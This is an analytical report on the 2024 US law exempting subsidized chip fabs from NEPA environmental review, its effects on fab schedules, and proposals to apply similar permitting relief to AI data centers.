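# The 2024 environmental-review exemption for US chip plants as a model for permitting AI data centers

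## What did the 2024 law exempt, and why did Congress pass it?

The Building Chips in America Act of 2023 (the 2024 Act) exempts many federally subsidized US semiconductor factories from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before deciding on them. President Joe Biden signed it on 2 October 2024, but its official title keeps the year in which senators introduced the bill. The law is an obvious precedent for speeding up permits for AI data centers. However, the exemption is only partial, because Congress removed the federal subsidy as a reason for reviewing a chip plant but left the other reasons in place.

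### NEPA and what sets it off

NEPA applies to federal agencies and affects companies only through agency decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the law applies when an agency is about to take a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment and has some discretion over the decision. Such actions commonly include issuing a permit or funding a project. A company that builds on its own land with its own money and needs no federal permit does not trigger NEPA. Still, agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year that are subject to the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

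Most of these actions get little study. Each agency keeps a list of categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that normally have no significant effect. If a proposal fits one, the agency checks for extraordinary circumstances, such as a sensitive site, and does no further study if it finds none. If the proposal fits no exclusion and its effects look minor or uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. This ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement. The statement must compare alternatives, and agencies normally publish a draft for comment. Few actions require an impact statement, but opponents challenge a larger share of those in court than of other actions.

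None of the three levels of review limits pollution. An agency can approve a project that it finds will do serious damage, as long as it studies the effects first. In the Supreme Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Limits on air and water pollution come from other statutes, chiefly the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. For a developer, NEPA means delay, publicity and the risk of a lawsuit over whether the study was good enough. That risk has shrunk since the 2024 Act passed. In a railway case in May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed both what agencies must study and how closely judges may second-guess them (Congressional Research Service, *Deference Squared*, 2025).

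Congress had already limited NEPA reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, while the chip bill was in preparation. The act generally limited an environmental impact statement to two years and 150 to 300 pages, and an environmental assessment to one year and 75 pages, although agencies can extend the deadlines. It also let agencies adopt one another's categorical exclusions and clarified when they may rely on a study of a whole program instead of a single project, as the Council on Environmental Quality notes in *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA) Amendments to NEPA*.

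The more important change for chip plants was to the definition of a major federal action. The U.S. Code now defines it as an action that the agency determines is "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility", and excludes nonfederal projects with "no or minimal federal funding". Congress did not specify in 2023 how much funding counts as minimal. The 2024 Act set a threshold for the chip industry alone, and a 2025 executive order on data centers later used a much higher one, 50 percent, for a presumption of its own.

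### How a subsidy brought NEPA to the fabs

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that build or expand fabs, the factories that make chips, in the United States. An office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, runs the program. NIST's guidance for applicants, *CHIPS and the Environmental Review Frequently Asked Questions*, explains a distinction that was central to the dispute. Air and water permit requirements apply to a plant regardless of how it is funded, while NEPA and historic-preservation review apply because the government is paying.

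A company that already owned its site, held its permits and had begun construction could therefore still trigger a new federal review by accepting a CHIPS award. Chipmakers had long dealt with state and local governments, which grant most US environmental permits (the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues under 5 percent), but NEPA was "new territory", according to *Implementing CHIPS*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Some estimates cited by CSIS put the cost of delay on large projects as high as 5 percent a year. At that rate, each year of delay on Intel's planned $20 billion investment in Ohio would cost about $1 billion.

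Senator Mark Kelly, the Arizona Democrat who sponsored the bill, told the Senate in July 2023 that factories under construction in Phoenix might have to pause for a "redundant Federal review", according to the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act* (2023). NIST's guidance says the program office cannot control what applicants do with their own money. Once a review has begun, however, construction that harms the environment or rules out alternatives can put the award at risk. Officials would not have ordered the Phoenix sites to stop, but the companies would have had to choose between building on schedule and protecting a grant worth billions, which would have made planning almost as difficult.

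The industry also argued that many of these awards should not count as major federal actions. In February 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) urged the program office to reconsider whether upgrades to existing fabs met the definition, or at least to decide case by case. The 2024 Act settled much of that argument.

### The exemption, clause by clause

The main provision of the U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024) is that a CHIPS award for an eligible project "shall not be considered to be a major Federal action" if any one of three conditions holds.

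Under one criterion, the work described in the application had to begin by 31 December 2024. This covered plants already under construction and gave all others 90 days from the signing to break ground. The text does not define "commenced" or make permits a condition, although a summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Building Chips in America Act*, describes this group as projects that have received or will receive the necessary permits.

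Another route exempts loans and loan guarantees of any size. The third exempts grants of up to 10 percent of the project's total estimated cost, and loans do not count toward that limit. A $20 billion fab could therefore receive $2 billion in grants without NEPA review, regardless of when work began. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion for its Texas plants was 12.8 percent of the expected investment, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). That exceeded the grant limit, so Samsung would have needed to qualify through its start date. A grant above the limit for a project where work had not begun by the end of 2024 meets none of the three tests and remains a major federal action.

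The savings clause is the part most relevant to any attempt to copy the law. It says that the exemption does not alter whether an activity is a major federal action "for a reason other than" its eligibility for CHIPS money. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers issues Section 404 permits under the Clean Water Act for filling wetlands. If a fab needs one, issuing it is a separate federal action, and NEPA applies to that action. Micron's project in Clay, New York, which involved filling more than 200 acres of wetlands, still had to go through review for this sort of reason.

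Congress paired the NEPA exemption with one from historic-preservation law. Under the National Historic Preservation Act, an agency that funds an "undertaking" must consult state and tribal preservation officers about the undertaking's effects on historic properties, and then usually negotiate a written agreement on how to reduce any harm. Without the second exemption, this process could still have delayed an award that was exempt from NEPA review. Federal funding also triggers some requirements of the Endangered Species Act, but the 2024 Act contains no exemption from that law.

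Projects outside the exemption may still qualify for a categorical exclusion, and the 2024 Act added many of these. It gave NIST eleven that other agencies had already written: one from the Economic Development Administration for buying machinery and equipment, five from the Energy Department, and the rest from the housing department, the Army and the Air Force. The Act also created new exclusions. The broadest covers a fab on or next to a site the company already owns or leases, if similar construction there is under way or complete and the new facility does not more than double the site's developed acreage or supporting infrastructure. Others cover Defense Department chip funding and Commerce's semiconductor research programs.

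Many summaries, including the one from Kelly's office, list these expansions with the exempt awards, but the law gives them less relief. An excluded expansion skips the assessment and the impact statement, but the award is still a federal action, and the historic-preservation exemption does not cover it. Congress also left open whether Commerce must check such an expansion for extraordinary circumstances. That question has become harder to answer since the signing, because the exclusion refers to a government-wide NEPA regulation "or any successor regulation", and the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded all of those regulations in April 2025.

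If a project still goes through a full review, Commerce has the first right to lead it, provided Commerce has its own decision to make about the project. The lead agency sets the schedule, so this lets the department with the strongest interest in finishing control the timing. Commerce may also rely on studies that a federal agency, a state or a tribe has already completed, if they meet its own standards or were done under a state or tribal law at least as rigorous as the federal one.

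### From bill to law

Kelly introduced the bill on 11 July 2023 with Todd Young, Bill Hagerty and Sherrod Brown. Ted Cruz of Texas signed on later, though Data Center Dynamics and others credit the bill to Kelly and Cruz. The U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2023), as introduced, went much further than the law Biden signed.

| Provision | Bill as introduced, July 2023 | Act as signed, October 2024 |
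|---|---|---|
| Work already under way | Exempt if it began before the award | Exempt if it began by 31 December 2024 |
| Small grants | Exempt below 15 percent of project cost | Exempt up to 10 percent |
| Expansions that do not more than double a site | Exempt | Categorical exclusion |
| States with equivalent review laws | Exempt | No exemption, but Commerce may rely on state studies |
| Lawsuits | 150-day limit for filing | No limit |

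The final law also dropped provisions from the early version that would have let Commerce delegate its NEPA duties to a willing state, barred any check for extraordinary circumstances under the borrowed exclusions, and made all federal agencies work from a single document. The change to the construction start date matters most for anyone using the law as a template. Under the 2023 text, a company could qualify at any time by starting construction before it received its award. The final text required construction to start by the end of 2024, so later projects could qualify only through the loan and small-grant routes.

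The sponsors first tried to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization, which Congress passes every year. The Senate added it to its own version in July 2023, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Applauds Senate Passage of CHIPS Permitting Legislation* (2023) records. In October the sponsors organized a letter with 119 signers from both chambers, but the final defense bill left the measure out. Bruce Westerman, the Republican who chaired the House Natural Resources Committee, had helped remove it because he disliked "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *Biden gets chips on his desk* (2024).

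That same week, on 14 December, the Senate took the bill out of committee and passed it on its own by unanimous consent. Senator Mark Kelly's office said in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Chips Permitting Bill for the Second Time* that the House now had the chance to take it up, which it did nine months later.

Some of the resistance came from people who thought the bill did too little. In *Want To Bring Microchip Fabs Back to the U.S.?*, Loyola (2024) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants NEPA cut back, blamed the delay largely on a few dozen House members who favored NEPA reform but not for one industry at a time. Loyola replied that reforms often start in one sector and spread once they work. The example was FAST-41, a federal program that began in transportation and coordinates and publishes permitting timetables for large projects. That fairly describes how Congress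 tends to legislate, but Westerman's objection also has force, because an industry with its own exemption has less reason to lobby for anyone else's.

House leaders brought the bill up on 23 September 2024 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and requires the support of two thirds of those voting. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of September 23, 2024* (2024) gives the result as 257 to 125. Republicans voted 178 to 13 in favor, and Democrats voted 112 to 79 against. With 382 members voting, the bill needed 255 votes, so it passed with two to spare. Axios counted 49 absences, including Westerman's, and four more members voting no would have defeated the bill.

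### The House debate

In the Congressional Record's *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), the bill's supporters cited delay, China and duplication. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican managing the debate, said NEPA reviews take four and a half years on average, which would defeat the purpose of a program meant to build chip capacity quickly. Lucas applied that figure too broadly. According to CSIS, it is the Council on Environmental Quality's average for environmental impact statements alone, between 2013 and 2018. Those statements are the most demanding kind of review, and the period predates the two-year limit Congress later set.

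Jen Kiggans, the Virginia Republican behind the House companion bill, said that the United States makes only 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and could not let federal bureaucracy delay fabs while the Chinese Communist Party spent billions to dominate the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. Kiggans also said the country had relied "almost entirely on China" for chip manufacturing, but Lucas had told the House a few minutes earlier that American technology companies get as much as 90 percent of their chips from Taiwan. Her mistake does not undermine the strategic concern, since Lucas was worried that so much of the supply is in Taiwan.

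Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, made the best argument for the bill, which was that it would prevent duplicate reviews. He said the Arizona fabs were already being built in compliance with federal, state and local environmental rules, and that only the CHIPS money exposed them to a "secondary" review that could slow or stop work for months or years. A NEPA study doesn't strictly duplicate a permit, because a permit holds a plant to a limit, while the study covers alternatives and indirect and cumulative effects, such as the habitat lost to a new access road. But comparing alternatives is of little use once a factory is half built.

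Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the opposition. She pointed out that Silicon Valley, where the American chip industry grew up, has more Superfund sites (places on the federal list for toxic cleanup) than anywhere else in the country, and she spoke of miscarriages, cancer and poisoned workers. She said towns such as Clay, New York, and Colorado Springs could be next. She also objected that the bill had not had a single hearing.

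Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called the bill a solution in search of a problem. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told the committee that reviews were on track to finish before any awards went out. Pallone added that Congress had already made chip plants eligible for FAST-41 and that the 2023 Fiscal Responsibility Act had taken loans and similar aid out of NEPA. He overstated the last point. The act excludes funding only where the agency lacks control over how the recipient later uses it, and Commerce appears to have that control because it pays out CHIPS awards as companies reach negotiated milestones.

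Lucas, who supported the bill, answered the pollution argument by saying it would not compromise the laws that protect clean air and water. He was correct, because an exempt fab still needs the same air and water permits, and NEPA never set emissions limits that an exemption could loosen. Lee's warning that the bill would "bring back the same toxic mess" therefore went too far.

The exemption limits what the public can find out about a plant, and when. Harry Manin of the Sierra Club told Bloomberg Law for *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024) that review reveals a wide range of impacts, and that without it communities would depend on whatever environmental promises the government wrote into its contracts with chipmakers. Chip plants released 3.8 million pounds of toxic chemicals in 2023 by the federal count, which includes waste that the plants recycled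 or sent for disposal. They also use PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that do not break down in the environment. The Sierra Club had asked Biden to veto the bill partly for that reason.

Lucas said the bill "limits the timeline for court challenges to these reviews", but neither the enacted text nor the copy of the bill printed just before the speech in the Congressional Record contains such a limit. The 2023 version had a 150-day deadline, and an early summary from Senator Mark Kelly's office, also titled *Building Chips in America Act*, listed it among the bill's benefits. The office's later summary does not. Lucas was probably working from notes on the older version. The 2024 Act did not change how long people have to challenge a chip-plant review in court, although an exempt award has no NEPA study to challenge.

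Within weeks of the signing, the White House was discussing chip plants and AI together. Lael Brainard, who ran Biden's National Economic Council, told a permitting conference that October that the country needed streamlined permitting to finish its fabs on time and to "build data centers fast enough" to keep its lead in AI.

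## Did the exemption speed up chip plants?

The exemption probably didn't speed up chip plants by much, although no one appears to have measured its effect. When Biden signed the 2024 Act, the Commerce Department was already well into the reviews that the exemption made unnecessary, and the largest fabs were under construction. Most companies that fell behind schedule blamed something other than NEPA. Micron's New York project had the most to gain from an exemption, but it still went through a full review.

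### Eighteen awards in nine weeks

By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies. The Congressional Research Service lists only one final award from before the exemption became law, $123 million for Polar Semiconductor on 24 September 2024. The other 18 came between 15 November and 17 January, or about two a week.

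The award dates are mixed evidence that the exemption cleared a backlog. Four companies agreed preliminary terms with the Commerce Department after the exemption was signed and had final awards by mid-January 2025, 10 to 14 weeks after agreeing terms. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had agreed terms in the spring and waited seven or eight months. But the four faster awards were small, between $18 million and $325 million, and Polar had needed only 19 weeks without the exemption. Wolfspeed agreed preliminary terms for $750 million two weeks after the signing and still had no final award in June 2026. Officials also had another reason to hurry, because Biden was leaving office on 20 January.

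In October 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo urged Congress to pass an exemption from environmental reviews, and that December she warned that standard reviews could set the industry's expansion back by years, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Micron, Intel and TSMC, which had together pledged up to $195 billion of investment, were among the companies at risk of delay.

She later changed her assessment. In the House debate, Frank Pallone cited testimony that reviews would be finished before any awards. That testimony probably came from a hearing on 26 June 2024. In his *Opening Statement* for that hearing, Pallone (2024) welcomed her back to the committee.

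Her department's records from that summer largely support her. On 28 June 2024, the CHIPS Program Office finished an environmental assessment covering all upgrades to existing fabs within their current footprint. Its *Finding of No Significant Impact* meant that none of that work needed a full impact statement. The office also published drafts for two larger projects. *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024), which covered buying and installing equipment in three Phoenix fabs, was open for comment until 27 June, and *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024) until 8 August. Reviews at that stage normally have only months left, so the exemption could remove much less delay in October 2024 than it could have when Mark Kelly introduced the bill in July 2023.

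### Which awards could have used it

Commerce works with each applicant to determine whether the 2024 Act exempts a project, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. A project could qualify through its start date, a loan or a small grant. The page does not list which of these applied to any award, so the published figures show only which ones a company could have used.

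Samsung's grant was above the 10 percent limit, so to qualify for the exemption it needed to have started work on its new plant in Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2024. It presumably had, since it originally planned to be making chips there that year.

TSMC's case is closer. Its package came to nearly $11.6 billion, but that includes about $5 billion in loans, which the Act leaves out of the calculation. The grant was $6.6 billion, according to Fierce Sensors' *Micron gets $6.1B from CHIPS for DRAM in NY and Idaho*, toward an investment that NIST put at $65 billion. That is 10.2 percent, or $100 million over the limit, but the published figures are too rounded to show whether the grant actually exceeded it. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned US investment to $165 billion, which cut the share to about 4 percent, but it already had its award. Qualifying through the start date was safer, because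 TSMC was well advanced on its first two fabs, though the Act does not specify whether starting one fab counts as starting all three.

Intel could probably have relied on its start date too. The funded projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon were all under construction when Commerce finalized Intel's $7.9 billion award in November 2024, according to ENR's *Biden-Harris Administration Finalizes $7.9B in CHIPS Act Funding for Intel* (2024).

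The exemption could not have made these companies break ground sooner, because they had already started building. It did remove the risk that a review would force them to pause construction, which was especially valuable to Intel and TSMC in Arizona, where Kelly had feared such a pause.

Micron is the only large recipient whose grant appears to be well within the small-grant limit, and that depends on counting its whole investment program. NIST now lists the award as $6.44 billion toward up to $150 billion of investment over two decades, or 4.3 percent. The original award supported only two fabs in New York and one in Idaho, and counting only those fabs would give a much higher share. Across all 40 projects, only two had grants worth 5 percent or less of their expected cost.

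### Micron in Clay, New York

Micron plans to build four memory-chip fabs over about 16 years on about 1,377 acres in Clay, near Syracuse. Construction would destroy 193 acres of federally protected wetlands and about 10 acres of other wetlands, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). The project therefore needed a Section 404 permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the 2024 Act did not exempt that permit from NEPA.

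The Corps began the federal review in March 2024 and handed the lead to Commerce a month later. Commerce announced Micron's award that December, well before the review was over, so Raimondo's forecast was wrong in this case. Instead, the department made payment conditional on finishing the impact statement. It published the draft in June 2025 and the final version in November, and approved the payments on 16 December. The process took just over 21 months from the Corps' notice, within the two-year limit Congress set in 2023.

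The wetlands made a federal review necessary, but they do not fully explain why the draft treats Commerce's own payments as the action under study. Micron's grant may have been small enough to exempt those payments. The most likely reason for including them is that leaving them out would have saved almost no work. The Corps needed a study for its permit, New York's environmental review law also required one, and the agencies were already writing a single document to meet both requirements.

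The CHIPS Program Office found that Micron's project would cause unavoidable harm. The draft review lists the loss of wetlands, endangered bat habitat and most of the site's streams, along with higher greenhouse gas emissions and traffic noise. Micron would have to create at least two acres of wetland for each acre lost, and it proposed noise barriers after the study found excessive noise at 51 of 138 nearby locations, including a nursing home. The project did not shrink as a result of the review. Commerce had concluded that fewer than four fabs on one site would probably drive Micron abroad, and the final decision from NIST (2025) lists a smaller plant among the alternatives ruled out early.

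Work started in January 2026. Opponents went to court that month to block the fabs on environmental grounds, and local groups pressed the company for a binding agreement on community benefits.

By then the opening of the first fab had moved from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. Construction Dive reports that Micron told a Syracuse television station it had updated its schedule to match construction times at other new US fabs. Onondaga County, which is helping provide infrastructure for the site, blamed the delay on shortages of labor and supplies. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2024 report that Micron had pushed back its timeline after federal officials commented on its plans for limiting environmental damage.

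Another explanation is that Micron decided to build in Idaho first. The Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that one company delayed two projects by two years so that it could add another elsewhere and bring it online sooner. The report does not name the company, but 3DTested's *Micron says New York chipmaking fabs still on track* (2025) reports that Micron was speeding up a second Idaho fab and moving CHIPS money to it. The two accounts probably describe the same decision.

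The review affected when Micron could start, since the company needed the permit and the historic-preservation consultation before it could build. Under the schedule in the June 2025 draft, site preparation would begin in the last quarter of 2025 and the first fab would be running by 2029. Work began only a few weeks later than planned, but the opening slipped by about another year. The review may account for some of the earlier delay, but the additional year seems to be due to construction times and company priorities.

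### Why other fabs ran late

The Congressional Research Service reviewed the funded plants in July 2026 and sorted the causes of schedule changes into four groups: uncertain federal funding, labor, customer demand and environmental scrutiny. Its main cases apart from Micron are these:

| Plant | Announced or reported | Change in start of production | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Phoenix fab | July 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | Too few workers able to install equipment |
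| Samsung, Taylor | December 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | Slow CHIPS payments, according to trade press |
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | January 2024 | 2026 to at least 2027 | Uncertain CHIPS funding, among other reasons |
| Intel, Ohio | February 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | A new site, chosen because of market demand and a larger project (the city) or partly because of residents' objections (press) |
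| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | December 2025 | 2028 to 2027 | Demand for AI chips |

The first three delays came before the 2024 Act, as did Intel's troubles in Ohio. Intel had slowed that project in February 2024 because of a weak chip market, Construction Dive noted when Biden signed the law. In July 2025, nine months into the exemption, Intel said it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. TSMC, under the same permitting law, moved its second fab forward by a year because it had customers waiting.

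An exemption could most plausibly have reduced delays by speeding up funding. Commerce had to finish any required review before it could pay companies, so a shorter review might have gotten them the money sooner. But when Samsung and TSMC announced their delays, Commerce was still working through applications and had not reached even preliminary terms with either company. Passing the bill in 2023 might have helped with the later stages of that process, but by October 2024, when it became law, most of the wait was over.

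Amkor's opponents worried that the sewage system would not remove industrial chemicals from the plant's wastewater. A federal exemption does not settle local disputes like this one.

The Congressional Research Service says the exemptions "may accelerate fab construction", depending on how much delay the reviews were causing, but it does not estimate the time saved. GAO has better data on progress but does not use it to assess the exemptions' effect. By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 project milestones, about half of them on time or early, and nine unfinished milestones were overdue. Those figures exclude Intel and do not separate exempt plants from reviewed ones.

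A proper estimate of the exemption's effect would require a list of the projects Commerce exempted and a way to account for the chip market's swing from weak demand to an AI boom. Early completions are poor evidence that the law sped up construction. The only funded project finished by July 2025 was an Arizona fab completed that June, according to MeriTalk, and most of its construction must have taken place before Biden signed the law.

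### Relying on contracts

Critics of the law worried more about what would replace the reviews than about schedules. The Sierra Club's Harry Manin called NEPA "the last remaining federal lever" for assessing how large fabs affect water, air and health. That is an overstatement, since the pollution laws still apply. His worry about relying on contracts is harder to dismiss, because he told Bloomberg Law that their environmental terms do not always materialize.

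Environmental commitments in the early awards were uneven. TSMC agreed to post its environmental compliance reports online. GlobalFoundries, which was expanding in upstate New York, committed to carbon-free power by 2030. But Manin found its promises on waste reporting vague and could not tell whether they covered releases into the environment. Judith Barish of CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of unions, environmentalists and community groups, said that in some cases the government had not demanded best practices.

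A White House spokesman replied that the administration had made sure the plants would meet federal requirements on clean water, clean air and endangered species. The Semiconductor Industry Association said NEPA reviews could take years "without providing significant additional environmental benefits". Both replies are about whether a plant obeys the law. They don't address Manin's question, which was how neighbors would learn about effects that the law permits.

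Later events have made his worry more credible. The two parties to a contract can rewrite it, and Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, according to GAO. Some amendments dropped childcare requirements. Intel's amendment, part of a deal that gave the government 9.9 percent of the company, removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached and the requirement to report progress on them. GAO does not mention changes to environmental terms, but the 2024 Act does not require Commerce to consult a plant's neighbors before making such changes.

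A full review would not have given those neighbors an enforceable promise either. People in Clay had two rounds of public meetings and an impact statement with long appendices on subjects including blasting and bats, but some still wanted Micron to sign a binding agreement to replace the wetlands and protect workers and residents from toxic chemicals.

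## Who has proposed similar treatment for AI data centers?

Several groups have proposed exempting AI data centers from some environmental review, but among the main plans, only Anthropic's clearly cites the 2024 Act as a model. The most detailed plan, from the Institute for Progress, relies on presidential powers instead. President Trump's July 2025 order on data centers uses a definition that Congress wrote in 2023. But when Biden signed the 2024 Act, Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, called it "step one of permitting reform", according to MacKenzie's *Biden Signs Building Chips in America Act*.

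### Five gigawatts in five years

*Compute in America* (2024) is a three-part series from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. It opened in June with a piece by Brian Potter on how to build a data center. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two parts, arguing that the United States should be able to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can train one AI model together, and five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear power plants.

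Part two, from October 2024, explains the target. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. Longer training runs and more efficient use of chips could account for only about 18 months of that growth, so clusters would have to grow from about 100,000 AI chips to about a million by 2030.

Fist and Datta thought every country would face the same chip shortages and engineering problems at that scale. America's particular problem was power. The Institute for Progress estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while US generation was forecast to grow by only 30 gigawatts. That demand estimate was the highest of five. The lowest, from Goldman Sachs, was about 20 gigawatts, still more than half of the expected US growth.

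New transmission lines took ten years on average, so the authors favored building power plants on the data center's site. AI companies could afford to pay extra for speed because electricity cost only about 5 percent as much as the chips and buildings. But a NEPA exemption would not produce more gas turbines, and GE Vernova, the largest maker, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

Part three, published in early 2025, proposed Special Compute Zones, regions where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power for clusters of at least five gigawatts. Likely locations included federal land, retiring coal plants, existing nuclear sites and areas suited to geothermal power. An "AI data center czar" would coordinate the agencies.

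### The Institute's permitting tools

The tool closest to the 2024 Act concerns federal loans. The Energy Department lends to new kinds of power plants, but it cannot pay out a loan until it finishes the NEPA review. The developer of a small nuclear reactor might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site studies and licensing before receiving any loan money.

The Institute for Progress wanted the department to create categorical exclusions for early spending that does little or no physical damage, such as design work, buying materials and drilling boreholes. The department could then pay out the loan in stages. The plan had some precedent in the Agriculture and Interior departments' existing exclusions for routine financial transactions. The 2024 Act's loan exemption goes much further because it covers the whole project. Under the Institute's plan, the money for construction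 would still have to wait for a review.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, could do more. Title I lets the government prioritize orders for turbines and transformers. Title III covers loans and purchase agreements, and some of its powers apply "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta argued that this clause probably covers procedural laws like NEPA, so agencies could shorten or waive reviews. They thought it might even let the federal government override local zoning. They acknowledged that using the clause this way would break with practice, since Defense Production Act projects had gone through NEPA until then.

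They also expected judges to be lenient, citing *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case, as a sign that courts may limit remedies when national security is at stake. The ruling was narrower than that. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it stored nuclear weapons at a base in Hawaii, and the Court held that it did not have to publish a study that would reveal the answer. A company that announces where its data center is and how much power it will use has no comparable secret.

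NEPA's emergency provision let an agency agree with the Council on Environmental Quality on a substitute for the normal review, as the Defense Department did during the Gulf War in 1990. A years-long AI buildout is less clearly an emergency. The Council also repealed the regulation that Fist and Datta cited in April 2025, though agencies still make exceptions for emergencies.

Two other suggestions went beyond what Congress did for chip plants. Agencies could keep classified parts of a review from the public, which would make the project harder to challenge in court. The Secretary of Defense could also invoke a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act.

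Federal land is appealing because local governments have limited control over it. However, energy projects there automatically trigger NEPA, which privately funded projects on private land can often avoid. Some of the Institute's tools would therefore remove a burden that comes from its own choice of federal land. Fist and Datta proposed looking for land that earlier development had disturbed, where agencies can often use existing NEPA exclusions.

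### Faster permits in return for security

In return for federal help, companies in a Special Compute Zone would have to protect their models from theft. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but a thief who copies the finished model can run it fairly cheaply. Fist and Datta argued that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing one another. A company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. Requiring security in exchange for faster permits and power would give companies a business reason to spend on it.

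Part two set a goal that the research organization RAND calls security level 4, which is enough to stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Part three listed existing standards for defense contractors and cloud providers as a baseline. It said these would not be enough and called for intelligence agencies to help screen staff, track hardware shipments and test the defenses.

This bargain's weakness is that it binds only companies that want the help. A developer that finds a private site and its own gas turbines can decline the offer and keep its security as it is.

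One of the Institute's precedents was the CHIPS Act of 2022. Chipmakers that took CHIPS money had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and to show how they would protect sensitive technology. The Commerce Department could take the money back if they broke the terms. The 2024 Act removed NEPA review from many of these awards but left the security terms in place. The chip program therefore already combined federal money, lighter review and security conditions, though Fist and Datta did not make that connection.

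### Who cites the 2024 Act

Neither part two nor part three mentions the 2024 Act, and neither does rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version that Fist wrote in 2025. Part three says that Congress "has not significantly reformed permitting", only months after the chip exemption became law. The most likely reason for the omission is that the papers were meant to identify actions a president could take without Congress.

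A note in part three points readers to Thomas Hochman's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), a survey of legal exemptions. A commission that advises Congress on China had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. Hochman pointed out that such a program would trigger NEPA and other environmental laws, and described the exemptions available under four of them. The survey's introduction does not mention the 2024 Act, and it deals with a government-led emergency program rather than permits for ordinary commercial data centers.

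The Foundation for American Innovation later adopted the Institute's idea. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, its advice to the Trump administration, called for Special Compute Zones on federal land and for categorical exclusions covering AI data centers and the power plants beside them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Build AI in America* in July 2025. The paper recommends "a narrow legislative exemption to NEPA for AI data centers on federal sites", explicitly modeled on the 2024 Act for chip plants. This is the last of its seven suggestions for speeding up NEPA reviews, and the only one that needs Congress to act. The others include studying the general effects of data centers before anyone picks a site, and reusing past reviews, such as one for a data center at a naval air station in California.

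Anthropic expected to use a two-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. Construction could take up to two years, so companies needed their permits by 2026. State and local zoning can take years, and the federal government has little power to speed it up. A company that builds on federal land avoids zoning but has to go through NEPA review, which the federal government can speed up.

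The 2024 Act is an awkward model for Anthropic's proposal, because on federal land the lease, rather than a subsidy, would usually trigger environmental review, and the Act's savings clause leaves such separate decisions subject to it. Congress would therefore have to give data centers a kind of relief that it did not give chip plants, even though Anthropic calls its exemption narrow. The proposal is narrower than the Act in one respect, because the Act also waived historic-preservation review. Anthropic would deal with historic places and wetlands mainly by choosing sites without them.

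Anthropic develops AI, so it would benefit from faster permits. The Institute proposes stronger protection against model theft in exchange, but Anthropic does not.

### Biden's order and Trump's

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump revoked it on 23 July with Executive Order 14318. The two orders differ on almost every point that matters here:

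| | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Lease Defense and Energy Department land for leading AI data centers | Speed up large data centers on federal or private land |
| Power | New clean generation to match demand | Favors gas, coal, nuclear and other steady sources |
| Environmental review | Priority handling within the normal process | New exclusions, and a presumption that many subsidies don't trigger NEPA |
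| Security | Lease terms on cyber, physical and supply-chain security, plus evaluation of models' national security risks | No conditions on protecting models |

Fist and Datta had asked Trump to fix three faults in Biden's order: it lacked a full plan for permits, insisted on clean energy and set weak security requirements. The Institute for Progress (2025) made its case again in a March submission to the White House on AI policy. Trump's order addressed the first two complaints, but it dropped the security requirements instead of strengthening them.

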